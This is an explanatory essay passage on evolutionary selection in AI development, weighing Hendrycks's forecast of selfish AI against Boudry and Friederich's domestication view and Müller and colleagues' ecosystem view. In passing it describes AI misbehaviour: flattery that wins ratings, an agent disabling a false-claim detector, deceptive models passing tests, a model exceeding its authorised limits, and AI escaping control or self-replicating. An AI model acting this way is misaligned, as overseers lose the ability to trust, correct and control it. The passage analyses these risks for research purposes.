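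Flattery can thus have the function of winning approval even if the model has no goal of being liked. If Butlin says a model has goals, he does not mean that it has anything in mind.

Functions and goals can also separate when one model is trained to copy another. Butlin denies that a system trained by supervised learning to imitate a reinforcement learner is an agent, even if the two behave identically. The imitator's flattery could still have a function by Millikan's definition. If developers chose a flattering model as the teacher because people liked its answers, the student's flattery exists partly because the teacher's flattery won approval. That would not be true if they chose the teacher because it was cheap to run.

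### Four traits of a language model

A trait can have an intended function, a selected function, or both. The table gives four simplified cases, and its last column lists what would support each verdict.

| Trait | Intended function | Selected function | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | To help users do what they ask | The same | Design documents, and records showing that versions lost out because they followed instructions poorly |
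| A new safeguard | To block dangerous requests | None yet | Design documents, and a history showing that no earlier version had it |
| Flattery that raised ratings | None | To win approval | Documents showing that nobody planned it, records of less flattering rivals, and lower ratings when testers remove it |
| A stray verbal habit | None | None | No plan for it, and no effect on ratings or choices when testers remove it |

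Following instructions is the easiest case because InstructGPT's developers aimed for good responses and people's judgements rewarded them. Even here, the intended and selected functions would differ if judges preferred answers that merely looked obedient, because the selected function would then be to look obedient.

A new safeguard has an intended function from the start. Houkes and Vermaas would add that the developers need some justification for believing it can block dangerous requests. A filter they know is useless and add only for show does not have the function of blocking them. The safeguard gains a selected function once developers keep it, or copy it into the next model, because it has blocked dangerous requests.

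"None yet" is accurate for a filter that engineers write by hand, but a model that learns to refuse dangerous requests through reinforcement learning already has a history of feedback when it is released. Its refusals have a selected function within training, even though no company has yet chosen the model over another because of them. As with the Price equation, the conclusion depends on whether we consider answers during training or whole models.

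The two accounts of function can disagree about whether flattery has failed. When a model flatters someone and wins a high rating, the flattery performs its selected function, but the model has failed by the developers' standard. When the flattery irritates the person, it fails by both standards. A trait can have a selected function that the people doing the selecting don't approve of. For example, farmers who weed their fields select for barnyard grass that looks like rice, and the function of that resemblance is to help the weed escape them.

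Flattery also moves into the first row of the table if a company discovers that flattery raises its ratings and decides to keep it for that reason, because the trait then has an intended function too. GPT-4o's warmth similarly gained an intended function when OpenAI built it into later models.

The hardest conclusion to establish is that the verbal habit has no selected function, because that requires showing that an effect is absent. Suppose a model starts half its answers with "Certainly", and testers ask 1,000 users to choose between answers with and without the word. If users have no preference, chance will typically move the result about 1.6 percentage points away from 50%. The test could easily miss a real preference of 51% to 49%. Detecting one that small with reasonable confidence would take roughly 10,000 users. Training on very large numbers of ratings might respond to a preference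 that the smaller test misses, so a habit that seems accidental may have a selected function.

### What the evidence can establish

Design documents are the best evidence of intention, particularly if the developers wrote them before seeing any results, because afterwards they may be tempted to describe a popular accident as part of the plan. A public document such as OpenAI's Model Spec can show that the company discouraged sycophancy, but not what each engineer expected from a particular change. A statement of aims also cannot show that a trait had the effect its designers wanted.

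To establish a selected function, we need records of which versions developers dropped and why. If every candidate flattered users equally, choosing among them cannot explain the flattery, just as choosing among can openers that all have steel blades cannot explain the steel blades. If a candid version lost because it was slow, we learn nothing from its loss about the function of flattery in the winner. A company that keeps only its winning models discards most of this evidence.

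Tests that remove the trait help show whether it causes success or only accompanies the real cause. But they measure the trait's current effect, while its selected function depends on what it did when developers or users were choosing. Flattery might have helped an early model but make no difference today because users have tired of it. It might also have entered a model by accident and become popular only later. In both cases, a test on today's users would give the wrong answer about its function.

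AI developers can avoid part of this problem more easily than biologists. A biologist cannot put a kiwi's ancestors back in their old environment, but a developer can save an old model and the program that scored its answers in training. She can then write pairs of answers that differ only in flattery and check which the old program scores higher. If it scores the flattering answers higher but today's users don't prefer them, flattery probably had the function of winning approval and may have lost it. Following Griffiths, we would call flattery vestigial once developers had made enough new versions to have had a real chance of dropping it.

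## Does developers' control make AI evolution a form of domestication?

Developers keep old models, so they can retest them, and they decide which model replaces each one. The philosophers Boudry and Friederich think this control makes AI development a form of domestication, which in this debate means that people control a population's reproduction. They made the comparison in reply to Dan Hendrycks's forecast that natural selection would make AI systems selfish. Two evolutionary biologists and an AI researcher have since argued that people who breed AI could lose control of it. The disagreement is partly about words and partly about what future AI systems will be like, and evidence could settle the second part.

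### Why Hendrycks expects selfish AI

Hendrycks published his argument in 2023. It runs roughly as follows:

1. AI systems meet Lewontin's conditions for natural selection.
2. Competition between companies and between countries largely determines which systems spread.
3. Natural selection tends to favour selfish behaviour.
4. So the most influential AI systems will probably be selfish.

"Selfish" here describes behaviour that helps a system spread at the expense of others, whether or not the system intends anything. A lion that kills another male's cubs is selfish in this sense, because the cubs' mother is then more ready to mate with him.

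Few people dispute that AI systems meet the conditions for Darwinian selection if those conditions are read broadly. Hendrycks, for example, counts any resemblance between successive systems as inheritance, so a model trained from scratch still qualifies if its engineers reuse an earlier design or data set.

Hendrycks's claim about competition is more controversial. Suppose one company tells its AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) never to break the law, while a rival tells its agents only to avoid getting caught. The rival's agents can do everything the law-abiding agents can, plus some profitable things that are illegal. Hendrycks expects the rival's agents to win business, and other companies to adopt similar agents or fall behind. He expects supervision to decline for the same reason, because checking an agent's decisions takes time and money. A careful developer cannot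 prevent this by making its own systems safe, since less careful rivals will still gain on it. But the example assumes that lawbreaking is profitable on average. If courts and customers punish it heavily enough, the law-abiding agents will do better.

Hendrycks also gives an example in which nobody breaks any rules. One AI system is easy to switch off, while another is used so widely in a company's daily work that switching it off would be disruptive. The second is more likely to be running a few years later, even if neither system has any drive to survive. But the company may have used it so widely because it was useful. In Sober's terms, there would then be selection for usefulness and selection of being hard to switch off.

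In an appendix, Hendrycks explains why he ignores the difference between natural and artificial selection. According to Boudry and Friederich, his reason is that the distinction has little "theoretical importance" in biology, since both processes meet Lewontin's conditions. They agree that both processes meet the conditions but think the distinction matters a great deal for predicting which traits will spread.

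### What changes when people do the choosing

The claim that selection favours selfishness comes from observing life in the wild. An animal that protects itself and gathers food usually leaves more offspring, whatever its surroundings. But people have bred many kinds of dog to be meek and obedient, and an owner may kill an aggressive dog or keep it from breeding. Such breeding still meets Lewontin's conditions.

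Boudry and Friederich accuse Hendrycks of shifting the meaning of "natural selection." They argue that he shows AI systems undergo it in the minimal sense, then draws a conclusion that holds only for blind selection. The criticism is fair on this point, because Lewontin's conditions alone imply nothing about selfishness.

Boudry and Friederich use Godfrey-Smith's idea that a process can be more or less Darwinian. For AI, they consider the most important feature to be how far agents with foresight direct the process. Such agents can try to produce useful variants and can choose which variants to keep. They think the choice of variants matters more, because a breeder who always keeps the gentlest puppies can get gentle dogs even if every new variant arises at random.

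If domestication means human control over reproduction, house cats are only partly domesticated, because most of them choose their own mates. Lord, Larson and colleagues (2025) are among the biologists who reject this test, in *A universally applicable definition for domestication*. The argument about AI does not require the term, because it depends only on people deciding which models to develop and release. GPT-4, for example, did not produce GPT-5 by copying itself and competing with other models.

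Boudry and Friederich stress that domesticated AI can still be dangerous. People have bred some dogs to fight, and an army that selected its AI systems for lethality would be domesticating them too. Control over reproduction is therefore a reason to expect docile AI only if the people in control want docility and can recognise it. Hendrycks could accept that people do all the choosing and still argue that competition leads them to choose badly.

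### Does competition make products more dangerous?

Boudry and Friederich answer this with the history of two risky technologies, one of which is aviation. Airlines have long competed for passengers, yet flying has become much safer. Passengers care about safety, and an airline that neglects it can lose its reputation or go out of business. After a bomb destroyed a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie in 1988, investigators found serious failures in the airline's security, and the legal settlements contributed to its bankruptcy. Regulation and a better understanding of physics also made flying safer.

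Their other case is nuclear power. The calculated risk of damage to a reactor's core fell over the decades, although some early critics had predicted that companies racing to build cheap reactors would let safety standards slip. Nuclear power now causes very few deaths per unit of energy, even counting accidents. Customers probably did little of the selecting, since a household cannot tell which power station its electricity came from. The case is therefore better evidence of what regulators can achieve in a competitive industry than of what buyers can.

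In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry also mentions a less reassuring industry, tobacco, whose companies designed cigarettes to be as appealing and addictive as possible. People controlled every step, and the product still harmed its buyers. Evidently, products can turn out safe or harmful under competition. A plane crash is obvious and kills the airline's own customers, whereas a smoker may not fall ill for decades. Flattery by AI is closer to smoking in this respect, because the people in Cheng and colleagues' experiments rated the supportive model more highly and did not notice that it was less objective.

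Hendrycks cites the move from rule-based programs to neural networks. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, followed explicit rules that its programmers could inspect. Developers later chose neural networks because they can do far more, although no one wanted systems that are much harder to understand. This example shows that a field can give up a property that helps with safety when a competing design works better, but it does not show the trend towards selfishness that his conclusion requires.

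Boudry and Friederich concede that AI differs from reactors and aircraft in ways that make it harder to regulate. A reactor has a few well-understood ways of failing, such as losing its coolant, while a general-purpose model could do harm in many unrelated ways. Engineers also understand reactors far better than neural networks. But Boudry and Friederich see no reason why either difference should favour selfishness. They expect a system with many uses to face many tests, and they compare developers who work with opaque models to breeders before modern genetics, who sometimes produced harmful plants by accident, such as potatoes that turned poisonous when a dormant gene became active again.

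### Breeders and ecosystems

In April 2026 the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels published *Evolvable AI* in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS). The paper considers AI whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can evolve, and it distinguishes two scenarios. In a breeder scenario, people set the criteria for success and control reproduction. In an ecosystem scenario, selection arises from an open environment and human control weakens.

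One of their examples of an ecosystem is Tierra, a computer world in which small programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time. Boudry recounts that such worlds have produced parasites, and parasites that live off other parasites, without anyone choosing which programs survived. The programs were far too simple to plan anything. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, makes the same point with rabies, a virus that manipulates the behaviour of mammals much more intelligent than itself. If evolving AI does become dangerous, that could therefore happen well before it matches human intelligence. Boudry agrees in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) that the debate has focused too much on that threshold.

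The two sides also agree that breeding is safer than open competition, but they disagree about how secure a breeder's control over AI is. According to Open Forum's *The evolution of AI*, Müller and colleagues accept that evolving AI is less likely to be catastrophic while people keep that control.

Müller and colleagues think some current methods are "edging closer" to an ecosystem, and give the Darwin Gödel Machine as their most striking example. Boudry rightly counts it as breeding because people set its benchmarks. But control over reproduction did not guarantee the researchers the trait they wanted, as they found when an agent disabled the detector for false claims.

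Boudry and Friederich treat directed variation as a sign that AI development is less Darwinian and therefore less worrying, while the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research describes it as a source of danger, because an AI system could improve itself by design instead of waiting for a lucky mutation. For instance, a language model might work out which abilities it needs to spread and find the code for them. Directed variation makes a process faster and more effective at reaching a goal, so whether it is reassuring depends on whose goal it serves.

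### Are many breeders still breeders?

Müller and colleagues object that Boudry and Friederich assume somebody is in charge. When a company publishes a model's weights, anyone can copy and modify them cheaply, and many users, hobbyists and competitors affect which versions spread. Müller and colleagues think this "looks less like husbandry and more like ecology".

Boudry answers that domestication has usually resulted from many people's separate decisions. Thousands of people produced medieval dogs and crops, often without thinking about the breed. He adds that having many breeders with different tastes should make it less likely that all AI systems develop in one direction. Dog breeding, for example, has produced both lapdogs and guard dogs.

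The answer works if the breeders want different things. If hobbyists adapt a model for poetry, chess and tax returns, nothing pushes all its descendants towards one temperament. But thousands of companies choosing independently could still favour the same trait if it raises profits for all of them. Hendrycks's argument depends on such shared pressure. Records of published models could help to decide between these possibilities by showing whether separate groups of developers keep versions with the same unplanned traits.

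Variety is also less reassuring if the worry is about the worst systems rather than the average. Breeders of fighting dogs have produced some dangerous animals without making dogs in general vicious.

Müller and colleagues also argue that selection continues after the original developer has finished. A company may select for docility, but a platform that uses the model may favour versions that hold people's attention, and criminals may favour versions good at attacking computers. They conclude that this later selection can bring "selfish" traits back.

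Boudry accepts that people may breed AI for attacks, but he denies that the resulting traits are selfish. These people are still breeding the AI, and the harm comes from their intentions. He compares calling such AI selfish to saying that poodles' genes manipulate people into breeding more poodles by making the dogs fluffy. Breeders' liking for fluffy dogs already explains why there are so many poodles, so describing the genes as manipulative adds nothing.

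Boudry is convincing about deliberate misuse, but the contrast between human intentions and blind selection leaves out cases where people choose which animals to breed without choosing the trait that spreads. Dairy farmers controlled their cows' reproduction for decades while the cows became less fertile. Similarly, a platform that keeps whichever version of its AI holds users' attention longest may spread a trait that nobody on its staff has noticed. People choose the versions, so the selection isn't blind, but their intentions don't explain the trait.

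### Does selecting for intelligence weaken control?

Müller and colleagues' main objection is that animal breeders never had to worry about selection weakening their control. They say people selected for traits such as the taste of milk, which did not affect how easily they could control the cow. Developers, however, select AI for cognitive ability, and people control animals largely because people are more intelligent.

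Breeders can select animals for controllability as well as for milk yield. Belyaev chose his foxes for tameness, and the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research notes that thousands of years of breeding have made domestic species more controllable. It is doubtful whether developers can keep selecting AI for controllability while they also select for ability.

Boudry replies that programmers have been selecting chess computers for strength for decades, and that these computers now play far better than any person but are no harder to control. He thinks a drive to dominate would have to come from programming or from thousands of generations of blind selection.

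The chess example shows that greater ability does not automatically bring a motive to escape. But Müller and colleagues' objection also concerns the means to escape. A chess program can only choose moves, so getting better at chess gives it no way to affect the people who run it. A system that gets better at writing software, persuading people or recognising tests gains abilities that could help it evade control, whatever led it to use them.

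Animal breeders would express the question as a correlation between two traits. Suppose developers could give every candidate an accurate score for ability and another for controllability. If the correlation between the scores were zero, as the chess example suggests, selecting for ability would leave controllability unchanged. If the correlation were −0.4, controllability would fall each round unless developers selected for that too. With accurate scores for both traits, they could hold it constant and still keep 92% of the progress in ability, just as dairy farmers could in the earlier example. If the correlation were −0.9, they would keep only

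$$\sqrt{1-0.9^2} \approx 0.44$$

or 44% of it. A company might accept an 8% loss to keep its models controllable, but a loss of more than half would put it under heavy pressure from competitors. Neither Boudry nor Müller and colleagues offer an estimate of this correlation, and it could differ between kinds of ability.

### What outward tests can miss

Boudry condensed his case into a letter to PNAS, *Domesticated, not feral*. In their July 2026 response, *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry argue that even careful breeding of AI can go wrong because its evaluation will inevitably be "phenotypic". They mean that developers will judge complex systems by their outward behaviour, which makes rare disasters hard to test for.

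The arithmetic supports them. Suppose a model does something disastrous in one task out of every million. The chance that a test of 10,000 tasks will reveal the problem is

$$1-(1-10^{-6})^{10{,}000} \approx 0.01$$

or about 1%. If users then give the model 100 million tasks, it will fail disastrously about 100 times. Developers who compared this model with a perfectly safe one would nearly always see no difference, so they could not select the safe one except by luck.

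In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry replies that breeders judged animals by outward traits for thousands of years without knowing anything about genes. This is true, and it shows that such selection can work well for traits that breeders see often. It is less reliable for rare faults, which are a particular concern in AI. A dog with a rare fault can hurt only the people around it, but a company may run many identical copies of a model, all with the same fault. Developers have an advantage over early breeders because they can examine a model's internal workings, and researchers have begun to identify what some parts of these networks do. That will help with rare failures only if researchers can recognise the causes without first seeing the failures happen.

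Deception is a harder case because, Müller and colleagues argue, deceptive models undermine people's ability to tell which systems are safe. Boudry answers that the apparent deception in today's language models mostly reflects the human writing they learned from. In a story about a rogue AI, a model writes what a rogue AI would write, just as it declares love in a romance. He adds that selection works against such behaviour because companies retrain their models in response.

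But companies can retrain a model to remove only the deception they detect. Suppose that 90 out of 100 candidate models are honest, 8 deceive people in ways the tests catch, and 2 deceive people in ways the tests miss. After the company rejects the 8, deceptive models make up 2.2% of those that remain, down from 10%. The tests have removed most of the deceptive models, but the company can't detect the deception in the two that are left.

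The deceptive models' share then depends on whether hidden deception raises a model's other scores. If it does not, deceptive models leave no more successors than honest ones, and their share should stay at about 2%. If it does, and deceptive models leave 1.2 successors for each one an honest model leaves, their share rises to 12% after ten rounds and 46% after twenty. Boudry is therefore right that a Darwinian explanation requires deceptive systems to outcompete honest ones over many generations. Retraining against visible deception does not rule that out, just as careful weeding did not eliminate the weeds that looked like rice.

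Boudry and Friederich argue that a system that hides its selfishness to survive selection must already be selfish, so selection cannot explain how it became so. They accept that such a system might be dangerous but would not attribute the danger to natural selection. Müller and colleagues reply that it makes little difference whether deception evolved or came from training, because deception from either source could give a system leverage over people. Selection can also spread a trait that it did not create, so a habit that a model picked up from human writing could still become more common if it raised the model's scores.

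### What does selection act on?

Boudry finds further support in *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything*, an essay in which the technologist Eric Drexler (2025) argues that people's ideas about intelligence come from evolved creatures and may not apply to AI. In a passage Boudry quotes, Drexler writes that selection in AI development acts on parameters, architectures and training procedures, "not whole systems facing survival pressures". He also points out that a single AI service may call on dozens of models for brief tasks, with no lasting entity that could have an interest in surviving.

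Boudry contrasts deception in nature with deception by language models. A moth whose wings imitate something else does not know it is deceiving anyone, but the genes for those markings become more common if the deception works. He thinks language models are different because a model's spread after release does not depend on how successfully it deceives anyone.

Customers also influence which models and traits last. They persuaded OpenAI to bring back GPT-4o, and its warmth carried over to later models. If a released model kept customers by misleading them about the quality of its advice, the company might run more copies of it and train successors on its conversations. This could happen without the model wanting anything, just as selection can favor a moth's traits without the moth wanting anything.

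Drexler's point about temporary systems doesn't settle the question either. Animals are also temporary, so Richard Dawkins treated the genes that outlast them as the units that selection preserves. In an AI service, the lasting units might be prompts, stored memories or pieces of code that developers copy from one system to the next. Selection could favour the units that get copied most, even if each system using them lasted only a few seconds.

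Drexler and Boudry have a stronger case if they mean that selection among whole models has been too brief to produce animal-like instincts. GPT-4o had five major updates in its first year, and if each counts as a generation, a thousand generations would take 200 years at that rate. Hendrycks answers that AI systems which build other AI systems could go through generations in minutes. Engineers can also change far more in one generation than a few mutations can, so the number of generations is a poor guide to how much a model may change. But large changes that engineers make on purpose are not evidence that models have undergone a long competition for survival.

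### A cancelled release

OpenAI's reported decision in September 2026 to shelve the release of GPT-6.1 Astra is a recent test of the domestication claim. According to Reuters, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, the company had planned to release the model in October, but in internal tests the model had not reliably stayed within the limits of what it was authorised to do. OpenAI reportedly kept the base model for further training.

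This looks like domestication. People tested the model, disliked a trait and kept the model from spreading, although this presumably lost them revenue. The decision is also evidence against the simplest version of Hendrycks's forecast, in which competition compels companies to release whatever performs best. But a single decision cannot show how long a company would keep holding back a model if its rivals released similar ones and took its customers.

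However, a lineage can continue after a developer shelves a release. OpenAI left no copies of the model in use, but the lineage continues if the company trains a new version from the same base model. Similarly, a farmer who refuses to sell a bad-tempered bull but keeps breeding from its parents may soon have another like it.

Whether the trait comes back depends on where it came from. If the shelved version learned to exceed its authority in a late stage of training, returning to the base model and changing that stage may remove the trait. If the base model already had it, or if the same tasks and rewards would produce it again, the next version may have it too. OpenAI would have to prevent it by retraining, which in the Price equation is a change in transmission. To find out which is the case, the company could train several versions from the same base in different ways and give them all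 the test that the shelved model failed.

The episode also gives some support to Müller and colleagues. Developers had been selecting and training models to follow instructions for years, yet a new model in this line still overstepped its limits. OpenAI's tests caught the problem before release, but they cannot show how many similar faults the company has missed.

### When an AI system does the choosing

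Developers' control over reproduction becomes harder to assess when AI systems help choose their successors. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its model Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervised the work, and Anthropic noted that it had used its own models to make the ratings behind these figures.

The percentage does not show how much selection Claude carries out, because research includes much besides choosing between models. Suppose Claude trains twenty versions of a model and keeps the one that scores highest on a test its supervisors chose. Claude is then like a farmhand following the farmer's instructions, and the supervisors are still the breeders. If Claude also writes the test, its supervisors control the result only as far as they understand what the test rewards.

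Boudry and Friederich anticipate a more extreme case, in which advanced AI systems plan their own development without people. They argue that these systems would choose improvements with foresight, so the selection would not be blind. They also suggest that natural selection may become less important as intelligence increases, since a highly intelligent system would have no reason to leave its future to trial and error.

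This is a good argument that such a process would not be blind, but it gives people little reassurance. Boudry and Friederich expect domesticated AI to be docile because people prefer docility. If AI systems set the criteria, that reason no longer applies, and the traits they select might be better or worse for people than those blind selection would produce. Selection fully controlled by AI systems would be neither blind nor domestication, so it is a third possibility besides breeding and going feral.

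Supervisors can already test whether Claude prefers models that write like itself by having it compare pairs of models that people consider equally good. If it does, the models it selects would gradually come to resemble Claude more, even though neither Anthropic nor its customers had asked for that.

### If control fails

Both sides expect serious trouble if AI systems start to reproduce and compete without people in charge. *Getting Back to Nature*, a review of domesticated animals that escaped and established their own populations, concludes that domestication is not always one-way. Müller and colleagues cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without supervision. They regard this copying as a possible route to an ecosystem, but not yet as evolution.

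A reader commenting on Boudry's essay observes that feral dogs still differ from wolves because they descend from animals that people had bred. Escaped AI would also start with the traits its developers had given it. How long it stayed docile would depend on how quickly less docile variants arose and how much better they spread.

The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research warns that any imperfect attempt to control reproduction will favour variants that can escape it, as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. Boudry agrees but expects a long contest that neither side wins. Computer viruses and the programs that detect them have competed for decades without a catastrophe, and parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction.

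The comparison with parasites is reassuring only if AI would need people as parasites need hosts. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research expects evolving AI to compete with people for shared resources, and a species can survive the loss of its competitors. Boudry notes that early humans helped drive several large animals to extinction. He thinks the case of AI differs because those animals were not intelligent, whereas escaped AI would have to compete with domesticated AI working for people. His argument is plausible if the domesticated systems are at least as capable as the escaped ones and people can rely on them, so it depends on whether developers can select for capability and reliability at once.

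### Words, forecasts and thresholds

Several of these disagreements would disappear if both sides used the same words, and the choice of words doesn't affect what a model will do next. Both sides could agree that hobbyists and companies each choose which models to copy, and still argue about whether to call the result husbandry or ecology. They could also agree that a model had misled its users but disagree about whether it had "deceived" them, since Boudry reserves that word for cases where something stands to benefit from the falsehood.

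Forecasts of how AI will evolve conflict, so at least one will turn out to be wrong. Hendrycks expects competition to spread systems that put their own continuation ahead of people's interests. Boudry expects customers, regulators and companies to keep selecting for obedience and helpfulness. Müller and colleagues expect that selecting systems for ability will make them harder to control. Researchers could check these forecasts by giving successive models the same tests of ability and controllability, and by recording which models gained users and influenced their successors.

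The two sides also disagree about what to do while the evidence is incomplete. Müller and colleagues invoke the precautionary principle, which holds that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective protection against serious or irreversible harm. Boudry objects that people often apply the principle without considering what they lose by avoiding a technology. He thinks excessive caution about nuclear power, for example, led to more deaths from burning fossil fuels. Even so, he supports a ban on releasing AI agents that replicate themselves. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research reports a stricter recommendation, that the reproduction of AI must remain under "absolute and complete" centralised human control, which Boudry's many independent breeders would not provide.

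A regulator would need some way to tell when a system was moving from breeding towards open competition. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose checking AI systems for five properties:

- They can create new copies or instances of themselves.
- Their prompts, memories, tools or code persist and pass to later versions.
- Something produces variation, such as fine-tuning, merging or self-modification.
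- Rewards, benchmarks, users or markets favour some variants over others.
- The systems can act on their surroundings, for example through a web browser or rented computers.

The list is useful because it applies to the whole system, not just the language model inside it. But the list alone does not distinguish a breeder's population from an ecosystem, since the Darwin Gödel Machine has most of these properties even though people control the process. The distinction therefore depends largely on the limits that Rana and Singh want developers to observe before a release. These include a ban on systems that acquire computing power or deploy themselves without supervision, and tests of whether people can still shut the system down in unfamiliar conditions.

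Rana and Singh call for measurable thresholds, but most of their examples are rules that a system either follows or breaks. They do not specify how often a system may fail a shutdown test or how many trials the test requires. If a system obeys 1,000 shutdown commands in a row, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, at 95% confidence. A regulator would have to decide whether that rate is acceptable for a system with millions of copies.

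They also want developers of high-impact systems to keep lineage records of prompts, memories, tools, merged models and reward models. Such records would show which parts of a withdrawn model survived in its successors, and whether withdrawing it had removed the trait that caused concern.
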